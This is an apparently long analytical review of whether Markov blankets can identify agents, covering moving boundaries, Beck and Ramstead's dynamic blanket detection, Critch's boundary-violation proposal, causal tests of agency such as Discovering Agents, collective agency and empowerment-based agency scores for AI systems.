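A chain of spins with unequal couplings would be a natural place to start, since it extends the six-spin test of Aguilera and colleagues to any length. Counting how often each arrangement of the blanket occurs soon becomes infeasible, because twenty spins already have about a million arrangements. Wang and colleagues instead represent the probabilities of the whole chain compactly. They then draw typical arrangements of the buffer between two small end regions and calculate, for each one, how far the regions still depend on each other. They also found that a standard way of compressing the representation can produce a false plateau, in which the dependence seems to stop falling as the buffer thickens. Anyone running the experiment would have to rule this out, because a real failure of screening would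 also produce a plateau.

The next step would be a version of Pearson's test with noise, on a grid where each point influences only its neighbours. As in the lattice of spins, the rings of points just inside and just outside a spot's edge would serve as the active and sensory states, and the coupling condition would hold as long as the edge didn't move. Fitting blankets to moving objects is a separate problem. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) points out that even when blankets stay still, the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. The two rings around one spot would contain about 500 concentrations, too many for Pearson's estimation method, so an experimenter would have to start with smaller spots or a one-dimensional version.

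The experimenter should first fix the largest dependence that counts as negligible, say 0.01 nats, and then vary the grid size, ring thickness and record length separately. Each measurement should also be compared with one from a matching empty disk. If thin blankets appeared around the spots but not in the empty disks, that would be the first sign in this system that blankets pick out organism-like things. Pearson's results so far suggest that they don't.

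## Whether a blanket can follow a boundary that moves

A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so the rings of grid points around a chemical spot can serve as its blanket only while the spot's edge stays in place. Organisms, however, move and replace the matter they are made of. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, one of Nave's examples, renews its whole membrane in roughly 4 to 10 minutes.

A Bayesian network can represent movement by dividing space into small regions and time into short steps, with one node for the contents of each region at each step. Suppose a grasshopper in one region hops left or right, depending on what it sees. Anyone drawing a blanket around it has to choose the nodes without knowing which way it will go. If the inside covers both landing places, it includes empty air as well as the grasshopper, and if it covers neither, it loses the grasshopper at the first hop.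 The difficulty grows with time, because after ten hops of one region each, the grasshopper could be in any of eleven regions, ten of which contain only air.

The grasshopper example comes from Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* presents it as part of an imaginary conversation, which Demski checked.

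### Demski's argument and Wentworth's reply

Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) sets out the general argument and credits it to a colleague, Sam Eisenstat. A fixed set of nodes can contain all of an agent and nothing else if the agent stays still or follows a predictable path. But almost anything we would call an agent moves in response to its surroundings, so no such set exists for it.

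Waiting until the grasshopper has landed doesn't help, because conditional independence is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once every value is known, no variable gives any further information about another, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket. Demski saw one solution, which was to give the network a node for each moment of the agent's life, wherever the agent is at that moment. But whoever builds that network must already have identified the agent, so they don't need a blanket to find it.

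John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, replied that the argument covers only "structural" blankets, meaning sets of nodes that cut the graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including a variable that depends on many nodes. The temperature at the grasshopper's skin is one such variable. It has a value whether the grasshopper hops left or right, though the value comes from a different region in each case. Demski accepted the point, marked the post as no longer endorsed, and explained that the argument had needlessly assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model.

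### Where the agent is

Wentworth still thought Eisenstat had a point, because specifying which function of the nodes is the blanket seems to require knowing where the agent is. Anyone who refers to "the agent's boundary" would then already be assuming the agent's location. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

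A small example suggests that both are partly right. Suppose the two landing places are independently warm or cold with equal probability, and the grasshopper hops left or right at random and remembers which way it went. Its memory carries no information about the two temperatures. But if we know its skin is warm, a memory of hopping left implies that the left side is warm, while the right side could still be either. Conditioning on skin temperature therefore raises the mutual information between the memory and the two temperatures from zero to 0.35 nats. Skin temperature is a collider, like the burglar alarm, because it depends on both the temperatures of the places and the grasshopper's location.

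Adding the grasshopper's position to the blanket brings the figure back to zero. As Demski held, nobody needs to know the position in advance. But the blanket has to include it as a variable, and someone has to supply a rule for determining it from the nodes, which amounts to a way of recognising grasshoppers.

Biehl (2017) had already argued in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that sets of variables are the wrong way to represent agents. In the Game of Life, one of Biehl's examples, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, using different cells as it goes. Biehl therefore identifies a thing with a pattern of *values* across space and time, not with particular cells. Biehl also notes that Friston's 2013 account picks out a structure at each moment but has no rule for matching it to a structure at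 the next. The match is usually obvious, but if two gliders collide and one emerges, it is unclear which of the two it is.

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), Biehl and Polani use the term "extent action" for cases like the grasshopper's hop, in which an entity, in the same surroundings, could have gone on to occupy different variables. A model that assigns the agent a fixed set of variables allows only "value actions", in which the agent changes the values of those variables.

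Biehl and Virgo (2026), in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, track gliders by looking for either of the glider's two shapes at every position on the grid, in every direction and handedness. This method can follow a moving glider, but only because the observer supplies the shapes and the list of places to look. They call the result an observer's partial description of the system.

According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply but pointed out that a blanket not built from an underlying causal model may lack desired properties. Demski guessed that these are causal properties, such as which variables are inputs and which are outputs. For example, one can raise the grasshopper's skin temperature by heating the air or by carrying the grasshopper into the sun. These have different effects on everything else, so "changing the skin temperature" is not a single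 intervention. The four-way partition depends on which variables directly influence which, so it needs these causal facts as well as conditional independence.

### Respecting someone's boundary

Demski wanted a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary" for AI safety. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which distils Andrew Critch's work, proposes one. It represents a person, a boundary and an environment as three parallel chains of events. Light from the environment reaches the eyes, which belong to the boundary, and the eyes send signals to the brain. The person in turn affects the environment through speech and movement.

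*Infiltration* is a direct influence of the environment on the person that bypasses the boundary, and *exfiltration* is such an influence in the other direction, as in mind-reading. The proposal defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Critch's more technical version separates the boundary into active and passive parts and measures infiltration using mutual information.

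The proposal's main hypothesis is that most, and perhaps all, active harm from AI consists of forcibly breaking this causal separation. Murder, for example, would violate a physical boundary, and mind control would violate an informational one. Real boundaries leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out, but people try to reduce the leakage. An AI system might locate the boundaries using causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring cause and effect from data.

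One commenter objected that it isn't much comfort to know an attack can come only through the expected channels. This objection seems serious, because a lie reaches its victim through the eyes and ears, so someone could be thoroughly manipulated without any infiltration. The definition also counts some things people want as infiltration. Radiotherapy, for example, acts directly on the inside of the body, and patients agree to it. A usable definition would therefore have to mention consent or force, which the blanket doesn't represent.

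### Labels that change

The philosopher Andy Clark accepted in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that in living things the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Jeff Beck similarly said in a comment on Demski's post that nodes can move between object, blanket and environment over time.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead develop this idea into an algorithm. They consider a flame burning along a fuse. If a blanket must always consist of the same pieces of fuse, any arbitrary stretch of fuse counts as an object but the flame does not. They want the flame to count and the arbitrary stretches not to. They argue that this requires a further principle, parsimony, for choosing among the enormous number of moving blankets in any system.

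The algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point on the fuse. At every time step, it labels each element as external, blanket or internal. Labels can change, but an element must become part of the blanket before it can switch between external and internal.

At the same time, the algorithm fits three sets of large-scale variables, η, b and μ, which summarise what the external, blanket and internal elements are doing. The version that Beck and Ramstead ran assumes that these follow a linear rule:

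next (η, b, μ) = A × (η, b, μ) + constant + noise

A = [[A_ηη, A_ηb, 0], [A_bη, A_bb, A_bμ], [0, A_μb, A_μμ]]

Each entry of A is a block of numbers. The two zeros mean that the external and internal variables never directly influence each other. An element's measurements depend only on the large-scale variables that correspond to its current label. For instance, the behaviour of an element labelled "internal" should be predictable from μ.

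Since neither the labels nor the large-scale variables are known at the start, the program alternates between them:

1. Given the current estimate of η, b and μ, work out how probable each label is for each element at each time.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate η, b and μ.
3. Update A and the other parameters, and repeat.

Beck and Ramstead ran this procedure at least ten times for each system, with 50 rounds of training per run, and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound. This bound is variational free energy with the sign reversed, but here the free energy is calculated for the researcher's model of the system, not for any beliefs the object might have.

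The researcher also sets the maximum number of objects. Beck and Ramstead allowed one object in three of their tests and 11 in the fourth. Bayesian fitting penalises needless complexity, so the program can use fewer objects than the maximum.

In the general form of the model, the blanket variables govern how labels change. An object's movements then give no information about its inside beyond what the blanket already gives, which would resolve the difficulty about the grasshopper's position. The implemented version drops this link to keep the calculation manageable.

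### A cradle, a fuse, a chaotic path and a cell

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end makes another swing out at the far end. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with up to three balls displaced. An earlier method, which assigned fixed labels based on the forces between the balls, always found one object centred on the middle ball. Their new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. A ball became part of the blanket only for the instant of a collision. In the second most common solution, the resting balls were the blanket between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

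The first solution matches how people see the cradle, but its blanket is odd. Most of the time no ball belongs to it, although b still has a value in the model. The blanket's appearance at collisions is also weak evidence of a boundary, because the algorithm forbids a ball from switching directly from "environment" to "object" and requires it to pass through "blanket" first.

For the fuse, the program trained on 200 simulated flames, recorded at 200 places and 800 moments, with measurements of fuel, oxidiser and temperature. It labelled the burning zone as the object, the front and back of that zone as the blanket, and both burned and unburned fuse as the environment. When one flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs produced less sensible labels, such as the burned stretch as the object, but these runs had lower evidence bounds.

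This is the most convincing of the four tests, because the labels move along the fuse with the flame while the fuse itself stays put. Surprisingly, the environmental variable tracked the flame's position, while the internal variable followed the release of heat and had little correlation with where the flame was. Beck and Ramstead take this as a sign of how much the environment matters, and the mathematics does treat internal and environmental variables alike.

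The third system was the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves along a butterfly-shaped path. The program labelled the point "object" near the left wing, "environment" near the right wing and "blanket" in between. The ban on direct switches between "object" and "environment" again requires a "blanket" label between them. Only one label is in use at any moment, so there is no inside and outside for a blanket to separate. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as a change of phase. That is reasonable, but it means that the program divided the history of one thing into stages rather than finding a boundary around it.

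The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel each other at different distances. The particles start in a random arrangement and gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating, tail-like structures. The program was allowed 11 objects and used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. These objects are a mix of stages in the cell's development and parts of the cell. When the membrane grew tails, the program classified it as a different object, and eight particles near the nucleus kept switching between objects. The program therefore followed the changes in the cell's organisation, but it did not treat the membrane as the same object throughout, as a biologist would have done.

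Beck and Ramstead present this work as an answer to critics who argue that blankets can't describe flames, organisms and other things that move, have leaky edges or exchange matter with their surroundings. They say their demonstrations show "definitively" that the framework can model such things, "thereby resolving this debate in the literature empirically".

The fuse example shows that a model can have a moving blanket and that a program can fit such a model. This answers the objection that blankets must be tied to particular pieces of matter. It does less to answer critics who say that finding a blanket depends on the modeller's choices, because Beck and Ramstead chose the number of objects, the number of large-scale variables and the principle of parsimony. They defend labels as useful for prediction, but admit that their algorithm doesn't predict reliably. The linear rule treats everything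 nonlinear as noise, and without fresh data the labels soon become equally probable.

### Found in the data or built into the model

Every result that this program can produce contains a blanket, even if the system has none, because the zeros in A and the ban on direct switches hold in every fit. The program does learn from the data where to put the blanket, and its placement in the fuse is sensible.

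This also matters for the safety proposal, because the model rules out infiltration, which is a direct influence of the environment on a person. An AI system that used the program to find people's boundaries would never register a stabbing as a violation, because it would have to treat the knife's effect as noise or relabel the wound as part of the blanket.

The simplest check is to remove the zeros and fit the model again. If the labels stay the same, the blanket structure did not help to find the object. This could happen because elements with similar behaviour may get the same label anyway, as the moving balls of the cradle probably would. Beck and Ramstead don't report this comparison.

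A stronger check would use pairs of simulated systems that contain the same moving object. In one of them, the researcher would add a direct influence from the outside to the inside, such as radiation that heats the core without affecting the surface. The program would fit each system twice, once with the zeros and once with those blocks of A free to take any value. If the method can discover blankets, the version with zeros should predict new data at least as well as the free version in the system without the direct influence, and worse than the free version in the other. If researchers look only at the version with zeros, and it gives equally tidy labels in both systems, the model's assumptions produced the blanket.

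The test needs enough data, because parsimony favours blankets in short records. Suppose the outside variable adds a tenth of its value to the inside variable at every step. Suppose also that the noise has a variance of 1, as does the outside variable given the blanket and the inside. Including the direct influence in the model then improves the log-probability of the data by about 0.005 nats per step. A common approximation sets the penalty for one extra parameter at half the logarithm of the number of steps. This penalty exceeds the gain until the record reaches about 650 steps, so in shorter records a parsimonious method would select a blanket that isn't there. The fuse recordings, with 200 flames of 800 steps each, would be ample for an influence of this size.

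The program could also hide a direct influence by making the blanket bigger. If it labels everything that touches the interior as blanket, direct influences between the interior and the outside are zero by definition. An experimenter would have to report how much of the system the blanket takes up and compare it with a patch that contains no object, as Pearson did with the empty disks among the chemical spots.

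Follow-up work has not yet settled whether a blanket can follow a moving boundary. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm to product design by adding requirements that the blanket must meet, such as a comfortable outer temperature for a cup. Each simulated cup has 30 nodes from top to bottom. On the same data from a double-walled cup, the requirements for an espresso cup most often gave a blanket of 3 nodes, and the requirements for a travel mug gave a blanket of 21.

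This flexibility is the purpose of the method for a designer, but it also means that the data allowed very different answers about where the cup's boundary really is. The result is not strong evidence about Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, because Possati's simplified program never checks for conditional independence. It assigns each node to the group whose average readings it most resembles, adjusted for the requirements. The simulated data also have the blanket's zeros built in. Possati offers the experiments as an illustration of the theory's consistency, not as empirical validation.

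Some other methods do allow a candidate blanket to fail. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a density, a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space that measures how independent the inside and outside are given the local blanket. A moving object could then appear as a moving pattern in this density, without a fixed list of nodes.

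Zarncke's program in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) groups variables that share a lot of information and tests whether each group has a blanket, within a set tolerance. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups. In simulations, it quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also treated separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke found the solar panel result counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense.

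Zarncke's program works with a fixed list of variables, so it can't yet follow an agent that moves, such as a grasshopper. Zarncke suggests describing each agent by quantities that stay the same when it moves, but hasn't implemented this. One could instead use Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to generate candidate moving labels, then apply a test like Zarncke's to data that weren't used to fit the algorithm. The test would measure how much information the internal elements carry about the external ones once the history of the blanket elements, including their positions, is known. It could then show that a flame or a simulated cell has no blanket, a result that wasn't possible for the cradle or the fuse.

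## Whether the partition tells agents from other bounded things

Even a perfect test for Markov blankets, one that worked for things that move, might not separate mice from rocks, flames and patches of empty field. Ramstead and colleagues do not expect such a test to separate the living from the non-living. They apply the free energy principle even to stones, and exclude only objects with no structure or no surroundings. The test might still separate agents from other things, because agency involves action and rocks don't seem to act.

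### The rock

Take a rock lying in a field and record four temperatures, each as a departure from its average: the air η, the rock's skin s, a layer just under the skin a, and the core μ. Heat passes only between neighbours:

- rate of change of η = −2η + s + noise
- rate of change of s = η − 2s + a + noise
- rate of change of a = s − 2a + μ + noise
- rate of change of μ = a − μ + noise

These equations satisfy the coupling condition. The buried layer counts as an active state because the core heats it directly and the air does not. The influences are also symmetric, so if the noises are independent and equally strong, the independence condition holds exactly. Friston and colleagues arrange their cell the same way, with active filaments under a sensory membrane.

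One active state is enough to make the rock an active particle, and the rock is also conservative if the noise in its layers is small enough to ignore. Someone with a noiseless record of the core could then use the last equation to work out the buried layer's temperature, and the equation before it to work out the skin's. The core therefore encodes a belief about the air. Da Costa, Seth and colleagues class an ordinary rock as inert, which is true only if the variables don't include a buried layer.

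A stricter definition could require active states to act directly on the outside. This would exclude the buried layer, which warms the air only through the skin. But it would also exclude muscles that act on the world through a sensory surface, which is how Friston and colleagues say much biological action works. A radioactive rock would still qualify, although nothing in its interior determines when a nucleus decays.

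Requiring the particle to be strange excludes the rock, because the buried layer heats the core directly. If an object's parts always influence each other in both directions, it can be strange only if its interior is isolated. The core isn't allowed to act on the skin, so the skin can't act on the core, and strangeness rules out the only other route, from the buried layer to the core. The rock is therefore excluded because heat flows both ways, not because of anything the rock fails to do. The thermostat still qualifies, because its signals run one way round a loop.

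Flames and fields are no easier to exclude. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* concludes from the symmetry of its equations that a blanket encodes the "policies" of both the inside and the outside. On that reading, the flame and the fuse each have a policy towards the other. Pearson's disks of empty field had thinner blankets than the chemical spots did.

### Changing what an action does

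A different approach identifies agents by why they behave as they do, not by their boundaries. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

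Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U):

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can change how slippery the floor is or how often the cheese is on the right, and let the mouse discover the change over repeated trials.

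| Setting | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the mouse switches to going left after either change, its decision rule depends on what its decisions bring about. Kenton and colleagues represent this by pairing each variable with a second one, its *mechanism*, which describes the rule it follows. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. Their algorithm changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow wherever another variable responds.

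The algorithm uses two further interventions to identify what the mouse is after. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, the mouse should also stop responding to the odds for the cheese. A variable that still changed in that situation would not be changing for the sake of its effects, so the algorithm would not label it a decision.

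By this test humans are agents, but a thermostat is not. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps running as before and makes the room colder and colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat *together with its designers* is an agent, since designers who knew about the cooler would have wired it differently. Similarly, they count the process that trains an AI system by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes. By the same reasoning, the rock in the pipe could count as an agent together with a plumber who chose it for its size.

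The test therefore has its own boundary problem, because its answer depends on how much of a thing's history one includes. The answer also depends on the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model leaves out the cheese, the algorithm identifies being on the right as what the mouse values. Their proof that the algorithm labels everything correctly assumes that agents always maximise expected utility and that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. The second assumption rules out false positives by definition, so the proof cannot show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

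Still, the test rejects some things that have Markov blankets. In one of the paper's examples, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and none of the three mechanisms responds to the others. Y is a Markov blanket between X and Z, and the algorithm correctly finds no agents.

### Why records of independence are not enough

Suppose a clockwork toy that always heads right replaces the mouse on the ice. In the original setting, the mouse also heads right every time. Both end up on the right in 75% of trials and get the cheese in 70%, so the joint distribution of D, X and U is the same for both, and so are all the conditional independences, which depend only on that distribution. If the cheese moves to the left, the mouse learns to head left and still gets it 70% of the time, while the toy's success rate falls to 30%. No one could have predicted this difference from the original records alone, however many trials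 they covered.

Waiting for the cheese to move on its own could replace an experiment, but only if nothing else affects both the cheese and the animal. If somebody moves the cheese and rewinds the toy to match, the toy will appear to adapt. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available, and leave the question of when agents can be identified without them to future work.

The coupling condition contains more information than the independence condition because it comes from equations of motion. Someone who knew all the equations for the mouse, including those for its learning, could change a term and calculate what the mouse would do. But the partition specifies only which influences are absent. The mouse and the toy can have the same partition, since both can have a sensory surface, moving legs and an interior between them, even though the equations within it take different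 forms.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They use *causal games*, which are causal models in which some variables are decisions. Each agent chooses its own decision rule in response to the other agents' rules, according to some utility and some standard of rationality, so the model does not fix these rules in advance. The usual standard is *best response*, which means maximising expected utility while treating the other rules as given.

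Jørgensen and colleagues start with a broad definition, in which a variable is an agent if its rule is a rational response, for some utility, to every possible setting of the other rules. A rock qualifies as an agent that is indifferent to everything, because any behavior is rational for such an agent. They point out that this description of a rock makes no false predictions but no interesting ones either. For a *non-trivial* agent, they also require the rule to change in at least some circumstances. As worded, this requirement still admits a variable whose rule changes to no purpose, because an indifferent agent is rational whichever rule it adopts. The mouse experiment's further check, in which the action loses its effects, would help exclude such cases.

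The second ingredient is *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. It needs a translation τ from detailed values to simple ones, and a translation ω from detailed interventions to simple ones. The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. One can intervene on the members and then summarise the outcome, or summarise the intervention and apply it to the simple model, and the results must agree. (The test that Heins proposed for the school of fish has the same form.) Several agents may be modelled as one if an abstraction exists in which a single agent takes their place.

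Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for an actor–critic system, a common design for programs that learn from reward. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither has reward as its utility. Suppose reward arrives with probability 0.9 in a good state and 0.1 in a bad one, and that action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and action 0 with probability 0.3. The critic rates the actions at 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor picks action 1. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the ratings to 0.26 and 0.66, so the actor picks action 0. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choice in both cases. The proof covers every other setting of these probabilities.

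Two agents with the same utility may fail to form a single agent. Say each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, they both choose 1, and the pair can be treated as a single agent. Collective agency therefore depends on how the members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

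One proposition gives three conditions that together ensure a high-level variable is not a non-trivial agent. First, the rules of all the parts underlying the variable are fixed, so they never respond to changes in any other rule. Second, the translation of the variable's inputs loses no information. Third, every high-level intervention has a detailed counterpart. The proof is that the parts respond to their inputs in the same way whatever one changes elsewhere, and since the translation keeps those inputs distinct, the high-level variable does too.

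The condition about lost information matters because descriptions of groups usually involve averages. Suppose a part copies one switch and is unaffected by another, and the high-level description records only how many switches are on. If the first switch is on 90% of the time and the second 10%, independently, then the part is on 99% of the time when exactly one switch is on. Swapping the two probabilities lowers that figure to 1% but doesn't change how the count behaves. The part's policy appears to have changed, although only the discarded detail has. The proposition is therefore useful mainly for descriptions that keep the members' inputs in full.

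### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried out their framework on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen of country c has the utility

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. The interventions reduce a, as a tax or a campaign might. For each intervention, the simulation finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone.

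The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in citizens' preferences affect their country's preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues used the model to predict pollution under 500 new interventions, and compared its predictions with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution level expected if there were no intervention.

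| Voting rule | Mean error, countries as agents | Mean error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. This total has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent by construction, and the 95% mainly shows that the network can learn. The result for the median vote is more informative because it was not guaranteed. But the baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the intervention. A fairer comparison would be with a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents.

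The random dictator rule picks one citizen at random from each country and follows that person's wishes. Each country then acts on one coherent set of preferences, but nobody can predict whose. The definition of an abstraction compares whole distributions of outcomes, whereas the experiment scores single predictions, so the rule's poor result is partly due to the random choice of citizen. A model that predicted the distribution of outcomes might do better.

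The contrast with the nested blankets of Kirchhoff and colleagues is clearest in the simulation, where citizens care about other countries' pollution but nothing else about them. If they also learn nothing else about foreigners, pollution levels separate each country's citizens from everyone abroad. Changing a country's voting rule leaves that boundary in place but can change whether the country behaves like an agent. The definition of an abstraction also does not require a boundary. A company whose employees all deal directly with outsiders could count as one agent if treating it as one correctly predicted how it would respond to interventions.

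The disagreement is even sharper for the lattice of spins. Its overlapping patches all have sensory, active and internal states, but each spin follows a fixed formula and would keep following it if the spin's effects on its neighbours changed. So by the proposition, no patch is a non-trivial agent, as long as the description keeps each patch's inputs in full.

### A proposed measure for AI systems

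Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose measuring agency in AI systems with the kind of model that Friston's theory inspired. They set three criteria: an agent's actions must stem from its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), they must follow from its understanding of the world (rationality), and an observer must be able to trace them back to those beliefs and desires (explainability). The method comes from psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and then look for the parameters that explain that behaviour.

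The demonstration uses a simulated maze with cheese at one end and an electric shock at the other, each equally likely to be on the left. The program can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it can't leave that end. The program has explicit probabilities for hidden facts and explicit preferences for observations, and it chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. It visits the cue first, even though it plans only one step ahead, because the cue provides one bit of information.

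Wilson and colleagues then score agency by *empowerment*, the most information that a choice of action could carry about the next observation:

empowerment = max over p(action) of I(action; next observation)

At the start, going left and going right both lead to an even chance of cheese or shock, so the program's three actions give it only two distinguishable options, and it scores 1 bit. In a trap, every action leads to the same observation, so it scores 0. After the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, and it scores log₂ 3 (about 1.585) bits. They call these intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

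But the same program receives all three scores, depending on where it is. Empowerment measures how much control a situation offers, so by this measure a prisoner would lose agency on entering a cell. The version they chose also ignores preferences, so a program with the same beliefs that acted at random would score the same in the same position. They considered a version that includes preferences, but a program that always goes for the cheese would then score 0 everywhere, because it never has more than one option it would take. The score also depends on how one describes the observations. A standard version of the maze has 24 observations, enough to give every action a distinct result, so empowerment is at its maximum before the program has learned anything.

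The mouse's test would classify this program differently, because Wilson and colleagues fixed its beliefs about what each action does by hand. If someone reversed the cue so that it pointed to the shock, the program would follow it to the shock every time and still score 1.585 bits after each visit to the cue. Like the thermostat, it would need its designers or a learning procedure to adapt.

None of this uses the Markov blanket. Wilson and colleagues specify the program's actions and observations at the outset, and never look for a boundary or test for independence. For an AI system that nobody built this way, an investigator would first have to decide what its beliefs, preferences and actions are, which is the difficult part. Wilson and colleagues also conclude that governance should use physical constraints for systems with zero agency, while highly agentic ones need controls that work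 on their preferences. The maze doesn't test any controls, and a physical constraint such as closing off one end of it would presumably restrain the high-scoring program too.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Defenders of the free energy principle can accept most of this. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* describes the blanket as a stipulated definition of a "thing", and adds that matters become more interesting once someone writes down a generative model. Ramstead and colleagues grant even a rock a weak kind of "monitoring" of its internal states. On this view, the partition is only a starting point. Rocks, thermostats, mice and people would differ in how much they model and how far ahead they plan, and it would be a mistake to look for a line between agents and everything else.

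It is reasonable to think that agency comes in degrees, as much of biology does, but the partition doesn't provide a suitable scale. Ranking things by how completely their blankets separate inside from outside would put the rock, whose separation is exact, above most living things. The scale has to come from the generative model, or from something like the range of changes a system can adapt to. A thermostat on its own can't adapt to any change in what its heater does, while a mouse can adapt to many changes, and a person can adapt to some just by being told about them.

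The partition could still help an investigator decide where to intervene. The mouse's test starts from given variables and includes no method for finding them. In an unfamiliar system, an investigator could use the sensory and active states as candidate variables, then change what the active states do and see whether the internal states respond. The blanket would then have a modest role in finding agents, by suggesting hypotheses that an experiment could reject.

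### An experiment with three heating controllers

The two kinds of test give different results for the thermostat and the lattice, but each side can say the other has misused the word "agent". A better experiment would compare how well the two kinds of test predict something both sides care about, such as what a system will do when its actions stop having their usual effects.

Suppose an engineer builds three controllers for identical heated rooms. The first follows a fixed rule. The second keeps estimating whether its heater warms or cools the room and reverses its commands if the estimate changes sign. The third makes the same estimate but never uses it. While the heaters work normally, all three behave identically and have the same sensory and active states. The engineer records them for a month, then asks people who favour blanket-based measures to predict from the records which controllers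 will still regulate the temperature when coolers replace the heaters.

Records of the sensors and heaters alone can't distinguish the three controllers, because they follow the same distribution for all three. Records of the circuits would show that two of the controllers keep an estimate, but not that only one of them uses it. If someone could still identify the adaptive controller from its partition and a generative model fitted to that month, the partition would be more informative about agency than the examples so far suggest. If nobody could identify it until the coolers arrived, the evidence of agency would have come from the intervention.
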